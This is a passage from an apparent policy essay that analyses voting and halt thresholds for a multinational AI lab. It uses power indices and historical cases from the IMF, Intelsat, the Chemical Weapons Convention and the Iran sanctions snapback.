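Zick and colleagues found a similar sudden drop with the Shapley–Shubik index. They proved that a member's score is highest when the threshold equals its own weight, although other thresholds may give the same score. In one of their examples, with 20 members and 439 votes, a member with 23 votes scored highest at a threshold of 23 and lowest at 24. They then drew random weights for 30 members, 100 times from each of three distributions. When the weights were close together, the worst threshold for most of the smaller members was usually one vote above their own weight. The pattern was much less reliable when the weights were spread evenly over a wide range. Small states negotiating a halt clause have reason to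 check the thresholds just above their own weight first, since these may give them no power.

Lower thresholds also make it harder to keep a model running. At a threshold of 34, eight of the 32 divisions leave it running. At 9, only one does, the one in which nobody votes to halt. Lowering the threshold gives A no more power to halt, since it can halt a model alone at all four thresholds, but its power to block a halt falls from 0.33 to 0.03.

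The Penrose–Banzhaf index is hard to interpret here. As the threshold falls from 34 to 9, A's index drops from 0.50 to 0.06, even though A can halt alone throughout. The index drops because some other member is almost always voting to halt as well, so A's vote rarely decides the outcome. This drop doesn't matter to a state that only wants to be certain it can stop a model.

### What a deployment needs once others can halt it

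A deployment has to pass its own vote and then survive any halt. If 25 of the 100 votes can halt it and the halt stands, its opponents must hold no more than 24 votes, so its supporters need at least 76. The effective deployment threshold is therefore 76, even if the deployment clause requires only 51 or 67. A formal threshold of 80 would still apply because it is higher. In general, the effective threshold is the larger of q and T − h + 1, where q is the formal threshold, T is the total number of votes, and h is the number of votes needed to halt.

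This calculation assumes that every member that opposes the deployment also votes to halt it, and that no supporter does. In practice, a government might vote against a deployment but hesitate to overturn it, which would lower the effective threshold. A supporter could also change its mind, so the halt clause can matter even when the opponents have too few votes to use it. For example, suppose the formal thresholds are 80 to deploy and 25 to halt, and A, B and C deploy a model with exactly 80 votes. The remaining 20 votes are too few to halt it, but B can later do so alone.

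By the duality result, each member's blocking power at an effective threshold of 76 equals its power to initiate a halt at 25. The scores for A to E are 1, 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0. With 67 to deploy and 34 to halt, the scores were 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. B has gained a veto over deployments and E has lost all its influence over them, although the deployment clause is unchanged.

Two of the eight coalitions that could deploy at 67 can no longer do so. B can halt a deployment by A, C, D and E, who have 75 votes, and C and D can halt one by A, B and E, who have 74. These were the only two coalitions in which E had a swing. The other three that include E could have deployed without it.

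Lower halt thresholds raise the effective threshold further, to 86 votes if 15 votes are enough to halt and to 92 if 9 are enough. The lab's power to act on deployments falls from 0.25 to 0.19 when the halt threshold drops from 34 to 25, then to 0.09 at 15 and 0.03 at 9. At 9, any deployment needs unanimity, whatever majority the treaty specifies.

Training runs could be even more exposed if the treaty lets them continue without a vote of their own. The halt clause would then be the only voting rule that applies to them. With a halt threshold of 25, such a run can continue only while members with at least 76 votes refrain from stopping it.

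### Halts that expire and halts that members can lift

All this changes if a halt is temporary. Suppose 25 votes can halt a model once, for 90 days. C and D can then delay a deployment that A, B and E support, but they cannot prevent it. The effective threshold for deployment is 76 votes during the halt and 67 afterwards, when E's power to block returns to 0.25.

The rule on renewal matters more than the length of the halt. If the same 25 votes can renew it every 90 days, the effective threshold stays at 76 indefinitely. If a renewal takes 34 votes, a small minority can halt deployment long enough for an investigation, but only a group that could have blocked the deployment originally can extend the halt. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports a related rule at the satellite organisation Intelsat, where the votes that the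 United States needed from other members for an important decision fell from 12.5 to 8.5 per cent after 60 days.

Even a short halt may be worth having. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* puts great value on being able to pause for a few months at a time while AI is advancing very quickly. The power to call a temporary halt would let a minority do this without giving it a permanent veto.

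Some drafts set no time limit on a pause. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty, which also contains the amendment rule, lets the treaty's agency order a pause in a training run until it judges that the run can safely proceed. Whoever controls that judgement controls how long the pause lasts. In a lab that decides by vote, the length of a halt would depend on how many votes it takes to lift it.

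Call that number L. Supporters of a deployment succeed if they have enough votes to pass it and either enough to lift a halt or so many that their opponents could not halt it at all. The effective deployment threshold, assuming that opponents cannot simply halt the model again, is

max(q, min(L, T − h + 1)).

When deploying takes 67 votes and halting takes 25, letting a simple majority of 51 lift a halt brings the effective threshold for deployment back down to 67. A halt then only delays deployment. If lifting a halt takes 80 votes, the lifting rule changes nothing, because a coalition with 80 votes leaves its opponents with 20, too few to impose a halt.

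A lifting threshold of 75 falls in between. If B halts alone, the other four members have exactly 75 votes and can overrule it, but if C and D halt together, A, B and E have only 74 and cannot. B therefore loses its veto, with a power to block of 0.71, and E regains a little influence, at 0.14. At any lifting threshold from 67 to 74, the other members can overrule both halts. A's halts still last, because the other four have only 60 votes.

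The Chemical Weapons Convention also sets a low threshold for starting an inspection and a high one for stopping it. A single member state can request a "challenge inspection" of another. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains that the treaty's Executive Council then has 12 hours to call off the inspection, which requires the votes of three quarters of all its members and a finding that the request is, for example, frivolous or abusive. The Council's deliberations do not delay the inspection. A halt clause could work the same way: the model would stay stopped while members argued over whether the alarm was justified.

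The "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran went further. Under the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, any participant could notify the Security Council of significant non-performance (UN News, 2025). The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. That resolution was subject to the Council's usual voting rule, including vetoes, so the return of sanctions would be very hard to stop once a participant had given notice.

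The design also reversed the effect of the veto. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* notes that the drafters built the mechanism so that permanent members could not veto the return of sanctions. They could still veto the resolution to continue the relief, so France or the United Kingdom could start the process alone and ensure that it was completed. Germany could also start it but had no veto to protect it.

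These three states used the mechanism in 2025. The Council failed to adopt the resolution, and the sanctions returned. The United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, shows that Russia disputed the three states' right to invoke the mechanism. A halt that one member can trigger is open to the same kind of dispute, so a lab's treaty would have to specify who decides whether a halt is valid and whether the model stays off in the meantime.

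The snapback was also slow. Security Council Report (2025) describes up to 35 days of dispute resolution before a participant could notify the Council, followed by a 30-day waiting period. That delay is acceptable for sanctions, but a training run that members suspect of being dangerous might finish before it ends. A lab would probably do better to halt the run first and resolve the dispute afterwards.

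### Does a low halt threshold protect small states?

A small state might welcome any cut in the halt threshold, assuming that it makes objections easier to enforce. The next table tests this assumption for E, which opposes a deployment in 16 of the 32 divisions and supports it in the other 16. It shows how many deployments go ahead in each group when deployment requires 67 votes and a halt is permanent.

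| Who can halt | Deployments that proceed against E's vote | Deployments that proceed with E's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 34 votes | 3 | 5 |
| 25 votes | 3 | 3 |
| 20 votes | 1 | 3 |
| 15 votes | 1 | 2 |
| 9 votes | 0 | 1 |
| Any two members | 1 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 34 to 25 stops two of the five deployments that E supports and none that E opposes. By this count E is worse off, whether it is worried about AI or eager to use it, because the new right to halt belongs to B by itself and to C and D together.

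At 20 votes the claim starts to hold. A and B can each halt alone, and any two of C, D and E can halt together. E's power to initiate a halt is 0.50, and only one deployment can still proceed against its vote. Lowering the threshold to 15 leaves E worse off because C can now halt alone. E's power to initiate a halt drops to 0.33, and it loses another deployment that it supports without stopping any more of those it opposes.

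At a halting threshold of 9, E can block any deployment it opposes, but so can every other member. As long as the halt vote uses the same weights, any threshold that lets the smallest member halt alone lets every other member do so too. The lab can then deploy only by unanimity. Coleman counted false alarms among the public nuisances that are hard to restrain, and the founders would have to expect some false alarms in the lab.

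Whether E should accept that trade-off depends on what it wants from the lab. A small state that joined mainly to prevent a reckless deployment may find a rarely active lab acceptable. A state that joined because it needs access to models it cannot build itself has more to fear from other members' halts than from their deployments. E's power to block a halt is at most 0.08 at all four thresholds in the earlier table.

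A head count can protect small members with less of a downside. Suppose any two members can halt, whatever their weights. Then only the empty coalition and the five single-member coalitions cannot halt. Each member can turn four of these six into halting coalitions by joining, so all five members have a power to initiate a halt of 4/6, or 0.67. This is higher than E's power to initiate a halt at any weighted threshold above 9.

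A deployment now needs 67 votes and the support of at least four members. Five coalitions meet both conditions: all five members together, and every group of four that includes A. A keeps its veto, and each of the others has a power to block of 0.60. The lab's power to act is 0.16, somewhat below the 0.19 it has when 25 votes can halt, but E, which has no influence over deployments under that rule, now has as much as B. Compared with the weighted threshold of 34, requiring four members rules out two of the three coalitions that could approve a deployment without E, and only one of the five that include E.

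A has more reason to object. It holds 40 of the 100 votes, yet it could no longer halt a training run without a partner, while D and E could halt one with 20 votes between them. The founders could meet this objection by letting either A alone or any two members order a halt. With a deployment threshold of 67, A can already veto any deployment, so the extra right would matter only for training runs and for models already in use.

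The head count also depends on the deployment threshold. If deployments needed only 51 votes, B, C, D and E could pass one over A's objection with 60, and A could not halt it alone. All five members would then have the same power to block, 0.67, despite their unequal weights.

Unlike counting votes, counting members has the weakness that two small states have the same right to halt whether they reach their judgements separately or always act together. A pair of close allies would in effect be able to halt the model as a single member. None of these rules would bind a state that had its own physical means of shutting the model down.

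## The International Monetary Fund: a veto bought with the power to initiate

The International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, has had unequal votes and very high voting thresholds since governments agreed on its treaty at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. It now has 191 member states. Each appoints a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head, to the Board of Governors, which makes the major decisions and leaves daily business to a smaller Executive Board. The United States, the largest member, insisted from the start on a threshold that would give it a veto over major decisions, and it still has that veto.

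A member's quota is its financial share in the Fund. It determines how much money the member must provide, how much it can normally borrow, and most of its votes. Each member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of quota, plus a number of "basic votes" that is the same for all members. The SDR is the Fund's unit of account and is based on five major currencies.

The founders gave each member 250 basic votes as a concession to the legal equality of states. This number did not rise as quotas grew, so basic votes fell from over 14 per cent of all votes in 1956 to 2.1 per cent in 1999 (Leech 2002, *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*). A later amendment, reproduced by the Parliament of Australia, fixes them at 5.502 per cent of the total. The IMF said in a 2008 report that such a reform aimed to give low-income countries a stronger voice.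 Each member now has about 1,450 basic votes. Tuvalu has 1,477 votes, nearly all of them basic, and the United States has 831,394.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists the main exceptions, some of which appear here:

| Threshold | Decisions |
|---|---|
| More than 50 per cent of votes cast | Everything without a special rule, including ordinary loans |
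| 70 per cent of all votes | Rates of charge on the Fund's credit, the interest rate on SDRs, suspension of a member's voting rights |
| 85 per cent of all votes | Changes in quotas, new allocations of SDRs, sales of gold, expulsion of a member, amendments to the treaty |

An expulsion also needs a majority of the governors, and an amendment needs three fifths of the members. Because the two special majorities are shares of all votes, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no.

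When a decision requires 85 per cent of the votes, any member or group with more than 15 per cent can block it. The United States has 16.49 per cent and can do so alone. Japan, the next largest, has 6.14 per cent and would need partners such as China and Germany, which would bring the total to 17.53 per cent.

### The founding dispute

In 1943, Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury and John Maynard Keynes, for the British Treasury, circulated rival plans for the Fund. White's plan fixed exchange rates in terms of gold, and changing them would take a four-fifths majority of the governing board, according to The Spectator (1944). Leech puts the American share of the votes at the time at 33 per cent. Based on the quotas in the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, it would have been about 28 per cent if every state listed in 1944 had joined. Either figure is comfortably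 above the 20 per cent needed to block a change.

Keynes objected to the four-fifths rule in the House of Lords on 18 May 1943 (Hansard, *International Clearing Union*). He conceded that it covered only a few major issues, but doubted that anyone would, on second thoughts, want to give a "negative veto to any small group". His example was the gold-producing countries, which might stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar even when far too much gold was flowing in. He concluded that the American plan, being more rigid, involved a somewhat greater surrender of national sovereignty than the British one.

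The neatest statement of the argument is that the rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it would increase American power to stop them. Leech attributes this to Keynes, in a letter of 12 July 1943 to the economist Jacob Viner, but it seems to be Viner's own. Kimura (2022) goes through the correspondence in *Jacob Viner on International Economic Order* and places the sentence in Viner's reply to Keynes of that date. Keynes had written on 9 June that he could not see why the Americans would want to be at the mercy of a minority. So Viner, an adviser to the US Treasury, saw the drawback of the veto as clearly as the British did.

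The United States had reasons to give up the power to initiate in exchange for a veto. It would be the main lender in a body full of likely borrowers, and Keynes mentioned the fear in America that his plan would make it the "milch cow" of the world. If the Fund failed to act, the United States could still lend on its own terms, whereas a decision it opposed might commit its money. Nobody knew in 1943 how the other members would behave. A veto would work regardless, while the power to initiate would be useful only if enough of them could be persuaded. A veto over quotas would also stop the other members from using their majority to dilute the votes on which the American veto depended.

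Keynes was not a disinterested critic either. According to Kimura, Keynes's plan would have given the United States no more than 12 per cent of the votes and the British Empire more than 15, while White's gave the United States over 25 per cent and the Empire less than 20. Keynes assured the Lords that he had not chosen his formula to give the Empire this advantage.

The Americans won, and the threshold has since changed with their share of the votes. Leech reports that it rose from 80 to 85 per cent in 1969 so that the United States could reduce its financial contribution without losing its veto. The amendment of that period, published by New Zealand Legislation (1968), applied the 85 per cent rule to uniform changes in the gold value of all currencies, a decision much like the one Keynes had used as his example. It also gave each member 72 hours to exempt its own currency from the change.

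### What the veto costs

Leech tested the argument by applying Coleman's measures to the votes of the Fund's 178 members in 1999, when the United States had 17.55 per cent of the total. His algorithm treats the eight largest members separately from the other 170, whose combined votes it approximates. He repeated the calculation at thresholds from 50 to 100 per cent, in steps of five points.

| Threshold (%) | Power to act | US power to block | US power to initiate | Japan's power to block | Japan's power to initiate |
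|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 55 | 0.36 | 0.920 | 0.520 | 0.251 | 0.142 |
| 60 | 0.22 | 0.983 | 0.276 | 0.411 | 0.116 |
| 65 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.112 | 0.608 | 0.068 |
| 70 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.794 | 0.026 |
| 75 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.927 | 0.005 |
| 80 | 0.0005 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.985 | 0.0005 |
| 85 | 0.000012 | 1 | 0.000012 | 0.998 | 0.000012 |

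When an 85 per cent majority is required, about one division in 80,000 passes. The United States can block all those that would pass, but its power to initiate is almost zero. Viner's "as much as" understates the loss. Raising the required majority from 50 to 85 per cent increases American power to block by 0.24 and reduces its power to initiate by 0.76.

Most of the gain in the United States' power to block comes by a threshold of 60 per cent, where it reaches 0.983. Raising the threshold from 60 to 85 per cent adds less than 0.02 to that figure and divides the power to initiate by more than 20,000. The veto becomes absolute only above 82.45 per cent, the share of the votes that the other members held in 1999. At 80 per cent they could still have passed a motion without the United States, although the table rounds its power to block to 1.000.

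The chance that a motion passes when the United States votes for it is the power to act plus half the Penrose–Banzhaf index, and the chance when it votes against is the power to act minus half the index. Under simple majority, 88 per cent of the motions that the United States supports pass, as do 12 per cent of those it opposes. At a threshold of 60 per cent, these chances fall to 44 per cent and about 0.4 per cent. At 85 per cent, roughly one in 40,000 of the motions it supports pass, and none of those it opposes do.

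Whether this is a bad trade-off depends on how much more harm an unwanted decision does than the loss of a wanted one. Suppose the United States is equally likely to support or oppose any motion. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 per cent is then worthwhile if an unwanted decision does at least four times as much harm as the loss of a wanted one. Raising it from 60 to 85 per cent is worthwhile only if an unwanted decision does about 120 times as much harm.

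Leech recommends that the Fund take all its decisions by simple majority. He argues that this would suit the United States too, because its power to initiate and the Fund's power to act are both greatest under that rule. The United States would keep a power to block of 0.76. The argument is convincing for a member that weighs the two kinds of error about equally, but much weaker for one that fears its partners will combine against it. The figures of 12 per cent and 0.4 per cent are based on the assumption that the other members vote independently. If they had all voted together in 1999, no threshold below 82.45 per cent would have protected the United States.

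Votes are also rare. The Fund's boards prefer to discuss a proposal until they reach a consensus, and Leech thinks the voting rule matters because everyone knows how a vote would turn out. A power to initiate of 0.000012 is therefore a poor forecast of how often the Fund acts, but it reflects how much agreement the United States has to assemble first. With today's votes, an American proposal needs 40 per cent of the other members' votes under simple majority and 82 per cent under the 85 per cent rule.

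### Equal scores for a member with a veto and members without one

Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, repeated the exercise for the current 191 members at thresholds from 50 to 87 per cent. She computed the results with a decision diagram and reports the normalised index. The table below adds each member's power to block. The values for 50 per cent are approximate.

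| Member | Share of votes (%) | Normalised index at 50 (%) | Normalised index at 85 (%) | Power to block at 50 | Power to block at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49 | 23.26 | 2.90 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Japan | 6.14 | 5.54 | 2.90 | 0.18 | Just under 1 |
| China | 6.08 | 5.49 | 2.90 | 0.18 | Just under 1 |
| Germany | 5.31 | 4.84 | 2.90 | 0.15 | Just under 1 |
| Brazil | 2.22 | 2.05 | 2.58 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
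| Norway | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Luxembourg | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| Iceland | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Tuvalu | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

On the normalised index, the United States has four times Japan's power at a 50 per cent threshold but exactly the same power at 85 per cent, where the United States, Japan, China and Germany all score 2.90. Of these four, only the United States has a veto at 85 per cent, because the other members together have only 83.51 per cent of the votes. If Japan alone opposes a decision, the other members have 93.86 per cent and can still pass it, and they can also do so without China or without Germany.

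The scores are almost the same because, when members vote at random, a total of 85 per cent is so rare that the coalitions that reach it usually do so by a small margin. Nearly nine in ten winning coalitions have less than 87.3 per cent of the votes, and any of these that includes Japan would fail without its 6.14 points. A coalition needs more than 91 per cent to win without Japan's votes, and only a tiny fraction of winning coalitions have that many. The index therefore gives a member whose votes are nearly always needed almost the same score as one whose votes are always needed.

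The other members could pass a change in quotas without Japan's support if they agreed among themselves, but they could not pass one without the support of the United States.

Coleman's power to block only narrowly separates the United States from Japan. In Leech's figures it is 1 for the United States and 0.9979 for Japan, which a table with two decimals would show as equal. Comparing a member's votes with the total minus the threshold is a more reliable way to find a veto than any index.

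Using the normalised index as a target gives stranger results. Leech calculated the weights that would make each member's score equal its existing share of the votes. The American weight would fall from 17.55 to 14.06 per cent under simple majority, but rise to 69.78 per cent under the 85 per cent rule. The United States can already block any decision under that rule, yet its weight would roughly quadruple because the index understates the power of its veto.

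### A threshold of 58 per cent

Petróczy mainly asked which threshold brings members' shares of power closest to their shares of the votes. The answer is 58 per cent by two of her measures of distance and by the correlation between votes and power, and 59 per cent by a third measure of distance. At 58 per cent, the United States scores 16.93 on the normalised index, close to its 16.49 per cent of the votes. No member's share of power differs from its share of the votes by a factor of more than 1.03.

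The reason is how the American vote divides the possible totals. If the other 190 members vote at random, their yes votes cluster around 42 per cent of the total. The American vote turns anything from 33.51 to just under 50 per cent into a simple majority, and the others' yes votes fall in that range about three quarters of the time. A small member is decisive less often, because its vote matters only when the yes votes of all the other members fall just short of 50 per cent. They are usually near 42 per cent if the United States votes no, or near 58 if it votes yes.

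With a threshold of 58 per cent, the vote on a motion that the United States supports is close, so small members' votes matter more than they do at 50 per cent, but they have almost no effect when the United States votes no. These effects roughly cancel, leaving a small member's chance of deciding the outcome about the same as at 50 per cent, while the American chance falls from about three quarters to one half. Shares of power match shares of votes because the United States loses power that no other member gains.

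The Fund would also be less able to act. Petróczy finds that 26.16 per cent of divisions pass at a threshold of 58 per cent and 23.28 per cent at 59, compared with about half at 50. The United States would have a power to block of about 0.96 and a power to initiate of about 0.34, which is much more balanced than under the 85 per cent rule. It would lose its veto, though, and matching shares of power to shares of the votes does not settle whether any member should have one.

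The American advantage under simple majority also depends heavily on the assumption that members vote independently. Petróczy gives an example in which one member has 20 per cent of the votes and many equal members share the rest. On the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index, the large member has 48 per cent of the power when there are 50 small members and 98 per cent when there are 200, because the small members' independent votes largely cancel out and leave the large member to decide. Petróczy uses the example to show how much this index can differ from the Shapley–Shubik index, on which the large member's share stays near 25 per cent. She prefers the Penrose–Banzhaf index, citing evidence from Leech on large shareholders in companies. The case for it is less clear for governments that consult one another before they vote, and some studies of the Fund use indices that account for members' preferences.

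### What middle-sized and small members gain

As the threshold rises from 50 per cent, the American share of power falls steadily. For members with roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the votes, Petróczy finds that the share of power plotted against the threshold forms an M. Their share is low at simple majority, peaks on either side, and falls again towards the extremes. The M is symmetrical because a rule with a threshold of 30 per cent is the dual of one with a threshold of about 70 per cent.

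In her explanation, the peak occurs because the largest members can no longer reach a high threshold by themselves and the smallest add too little, so a winning coalition has to include several middle-sized members. At still higher thresholds a coalition needs nearly everyone, so small members have almost as many swings as large ones and the middle-sized members' share shrinks. Under unanimity all 191 members would have an equal share of 0.52 per cent.

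The smaller the member, the further from 50 per cent its peak lies. Norway and Luxembourg still have M-shaped curves, with the humps further out. Iceland has a single peak close to unanimity. The curves for Malawi, Djibouti and Timor-Leste, each with at most 0.06 per cent of the votes, stay near zero over most of the range.

With a required majority of 85 per cent, the six largest members have a smaller share of power than at 50 per cent, and the other 185 have a larger one. Luxembourg's normalised score, for example, rises from 0.27 to 0.48 per cent. The total being shared is much smaller at 85 per cent, so this is not a transfer of power from large states to small ones. If the power to act is as low as in Leech's calculation, Luxembourg's power to initiate drops from about 0.009 to about 0.000002. American power to initiate falls by a larger factor, so Luxembourg's share rises even though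 both countries lose nearly all their power to initiate.

Luxembourg does gain power to block, from about 0.009 to 0.17. But the higher figure reflects random coalitions that barely clear the threshold. If the Fund's members negotiate a proposal until nearly all of them agree, it may have 95 per cent of the votes, and a member with 0.29 per cent cannot defeat it. The threshold and larger members' vetoes give a small state most of its protection against unwanted decisions, as they do for member D in the five-member lab.

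### A veto that works by delay

The Fund's most recent quota increase shows how a veto can operate even when its holder supports the proposal. Members agreed on the increase in 2023, but it cannot take effect until members with at least 85 per cent of all quotas have consented in writing (IMF 2025), which is impossible without the United States. The US Treasury secretary has said the administration is committed to getting Congress's approval, but Lawder, a journalist, reported in 2026 that a spending bill passed in March had left the increase out. In May 2026 the Fund published another paper on the consent period, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (IMF 2026).

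An earlier reform had waited more than five years for Congress, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. American law also requires congressional approval for amendments to the Fund's treaty, so the Congressional Research Service's *International Monetary Fund (IMF) Reform* concludes that Congress has a veto over them. Voting indices treat a state as a single voter, but the American administration can agree to a reform and still wait years for Congress to approve it, and other members cannot tell whether Congress is refusing or delaying.

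### What carries over to a deployment threshold

Given the Fund's figures, the largest state in a joint AI lab has reason to ask how certain it needs to be of blocking a decision. A threshold somewhat above one half may give it nearly all the blocking power of a veto if its partners judge each model independently. To be sure of blocking a model that all of them support, it needs a full veto and must accept the whole reduction in its power to initiate that comes with one. The ratio of 120 to 1 is hard to justify for most financial decisions, but it may look reasonable to a government that thinks a bad deployment could be catastrophic and a missed one would merely be expensive.

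A veto would also reduce the power to act much less in a small lab, because fewer independent voters must agree. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the five-member lab has about 300 times as much power to act as the Fund had in 1999. If a lab began with five members and later admitted thirty more, its power to act would fall some way towards the Fund's, even if its deployment clause stayed the same.

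The Fund also reserves its highest threshold, 85 per cent, for decisions such as changing quotas or amending the treaty. An ordinary loan needs only a simple majority, so the United States has no formal veto over lending. A vote to deploy a model resembles a loan decision because it is a recurring part of operations, but it also resembles a treaty amendment because its effects may be hard to reverse. A lab that required 85 per cent for every model would be applying the Fund's threshold for constitutional changes to routine decisions. It could instead require 85 per cent only for changes in members' votes and for models above some level of risk, though the members would then have to agree on who assesses the risk.

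Financial proposals are easier to adjust than decisions to deploy a model. Negotiators can trim a quota increase or spread it over several years until it has enough support, and the amendment of the 1960s let a member keep its own currency out of a general change. A lab can also stage a release or restrict access to a model, but a state that votes against a deployment cannot exempt itself from the effects if the model causes harm abroad.

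The Fund and a joint AI lab differ most in what happens when a vote fails. At the Fund, the old quotas stay in force, which may be unfair to growing economies but is rarely dangerous. In a lab, a training run continues if a vote to halt it fails, so copying the Fund's 85 per cent threshold would make the run hard to stop.

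## Intelsat, 1964 to 2001: limiting the largest member's veto

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned and ran a shared system of communications satellites. Governments founded it in 1964, and its members privatised it in 2001. It had a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. Each member invested in the system according to its actual or expected use of the satellites, and had votes in proportion to its investment. A government could name a telecommunications operator to invest and vote in its place. The American operator was COMSAT, a private company that Congress had set up in 1962. COMSAT also managed the system.

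Writers on joint AI projects cite Intelsat because the United States could have built the system alone and chose not to. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats it as proof that several states can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, and a 2026 proposal for an international AGI project borrows from its design. Intelsat's voting rules are relevant here because its members twice had to decide what to do about a state with far more votes than any other, and chose differently each time.

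### A majority that needed partners

The first rules, set out in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each representative on the governing committee votes equal to its percentage share of the investment. The committee was to seek unanimity and, if that failed, decide by a majority of the votes cast. On fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and charges, a decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held.

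*Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists the original shares. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes, the United Kingdom 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2 each. Ten smaller members shared the remaining 5.7. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, which looks like a mistake. The agreement let later members dilute the founders' shares by up to 17 per cent, which would have reduced a share of 60.1 per cent to 49.9, but a share of 61 per cent only to 50.6, still a majority.

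On ordinary matters the United States was therefore a dictator in the technical sense, with a power to block and a power to initiate both equal to 1. Decisions on the fourteen listed matters required 73.5 votes. The United States could still block these decisions, because the other members had only 39 votes, but it could not pass them alone.

A seat on the committee required 1.5 votes, and members with fewer could pool theirs. In the calculations below, Belgium and the Netherlands share one seat, the three Scandinavian members another, and Spain and Portugal a third, while Austria, Ireland and Vatican City, with 0.6 votes between them, have no seat. This grouping gives a committee of twelve. It is an illustrative assumption, but the weights are documented.

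| Member or group | Votes | Power to block at a margin of 12.5 | at 8.5 | Power to initiate at a margin of 12.5 | at 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| France, West Germany (each) | 6.1 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Canada | 3.75 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Scandinavian group | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

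The second margin, 8.5, applied after 60 days without a decision. It covered only some of the fourteen matters: the satellites for the first global coverage, and certain budget items, contracts and launches in the opening phases.

Individual partners had little power to block an American proposal, but several could do so together. At the 12.5 margin, opponents needed more than 25.9 of the 38.4 votes outside the American seat, which took at least five of the eleven other seats. The eight European seats had 29.9 votes, so they could block a proposal together, but not if Britain, France or Germany defected. The United States could pass a proposal with only Britain and France, but not with only France and Germany, whose 12.2 votes fell just short.

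After 60 days the opponents needed more than 29.9 votes, and Europe had exactly 29.9. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, precisely the reduced margin, so the United States could go ahead with the support of those three and no Europeans. This can hardly be an accident, since according to Forethought the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and the United States had insisted on bringing in the other three as a counterweight. If the eight European seats always voted together, their joint power to block would be 1 at the first margin and 7/9 at the second. Europe could delay an urgent decision for two months, but after that it needed at least one of the three to keep blocking it.

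The margin reduced the committee's power to act only slightly. That power was 0.50 on ordinary matters, 0.41 when the United States needed 12.5 further votes and 0.47 when it needed 8.5.

### What happened as the American share fell

Under the interim rules, the United States could gain influence even as new members joined and its share of the votes declined, because the number of votes it needed from other members was fixed at 12.5. When it held 61 votes, it needed 12.5 of the other members' 39, or 32 per cent. If new members had diluted its share to the limit, it would have needed 12.5 of 49.4, or 25 per cent. With a fixed threshold of 73.5 votes, it would have needed 46 per cent of the other members' votes at that limit.

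Europe's joint veto also depended on the non-European partners having fewer than 12.5 votes. Each new member from outside Europe would have weakened this safeguard for the founding allies. Once these newcomers held about 4.4 per cent of the total, the United States could reach the margin without any European support.

The American veto, by contrast, was safe. Under this rule the largest member can block any listed decision if the others' combined votes are less than its own plus 12.5. This is the case whenever its share is above 43.75 per cent.

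### Removing a veto without removing votes

The interim agreement required its members to negotiate a permanent one. In its opening proposal of October 1967, the United States offered to cap any member's vote at 50 per cent and asked for a two-thirds majority on all substantive matters (*Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*). A member with half the votes can block any decision that needs two thirds, so the United States would have given up its majority but kept its veto.

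The European governments wanted more, demanding that no one, two or three of the largest investors should be able to "prevent or impose a decision" by weight of votes (quoted in Doyle and Miller, 1968). In that internal American paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, Doyle and Miller concluded that the United States could not obtain a permanent agreement that kept its veto. They compared two ways of giving it up: the United States could accept fewer votes, or the treaty could rule out a veto by one, two or three members. They strongly preferred the second, which "would not reduce our affirmative voting strength".

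This is Coleman's distinction between blocking and initiating, made in the same year as his RAND paper and apparently independently of it. Doyle and Miller thought a ban on vetoes by any two members would do the United States little harm, because on an important matter it could almost certainly find two others unwilling to overrule it. They also advised against giving up the veto without getting something in return, and suggested asking for a guaranteed period of years with COMSAT as manager.

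The permanent agreement, which entered into force in February 1973, used both methods. The text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), and JAXA's *Article IX* reproduces the clause on the Board of Governors. It has three parts that matter here:

- No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the Board. Any excess went to the other governors in equal parts.
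- A substantive decision could pass with two thirds of the votes, provided that at least four governors supported it.
- Alternatively, it could pass with the support of all the governors except three, whatever their weight.

Three large investors could not impose a decision, because of the four-governor minimum, or block one, because of the alternative route. Together, the two provisions met the European demand almost word for word.

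A governor with 40 per cent of the vote could still defeat any proposal on the first route, because the others had only 60 per cent. To defeat it on the second as well, that governor needed three others to vote no, whatever their voting shares. The largest member could therefore still block proposals with a little support, but it no longer had an absolute veto.

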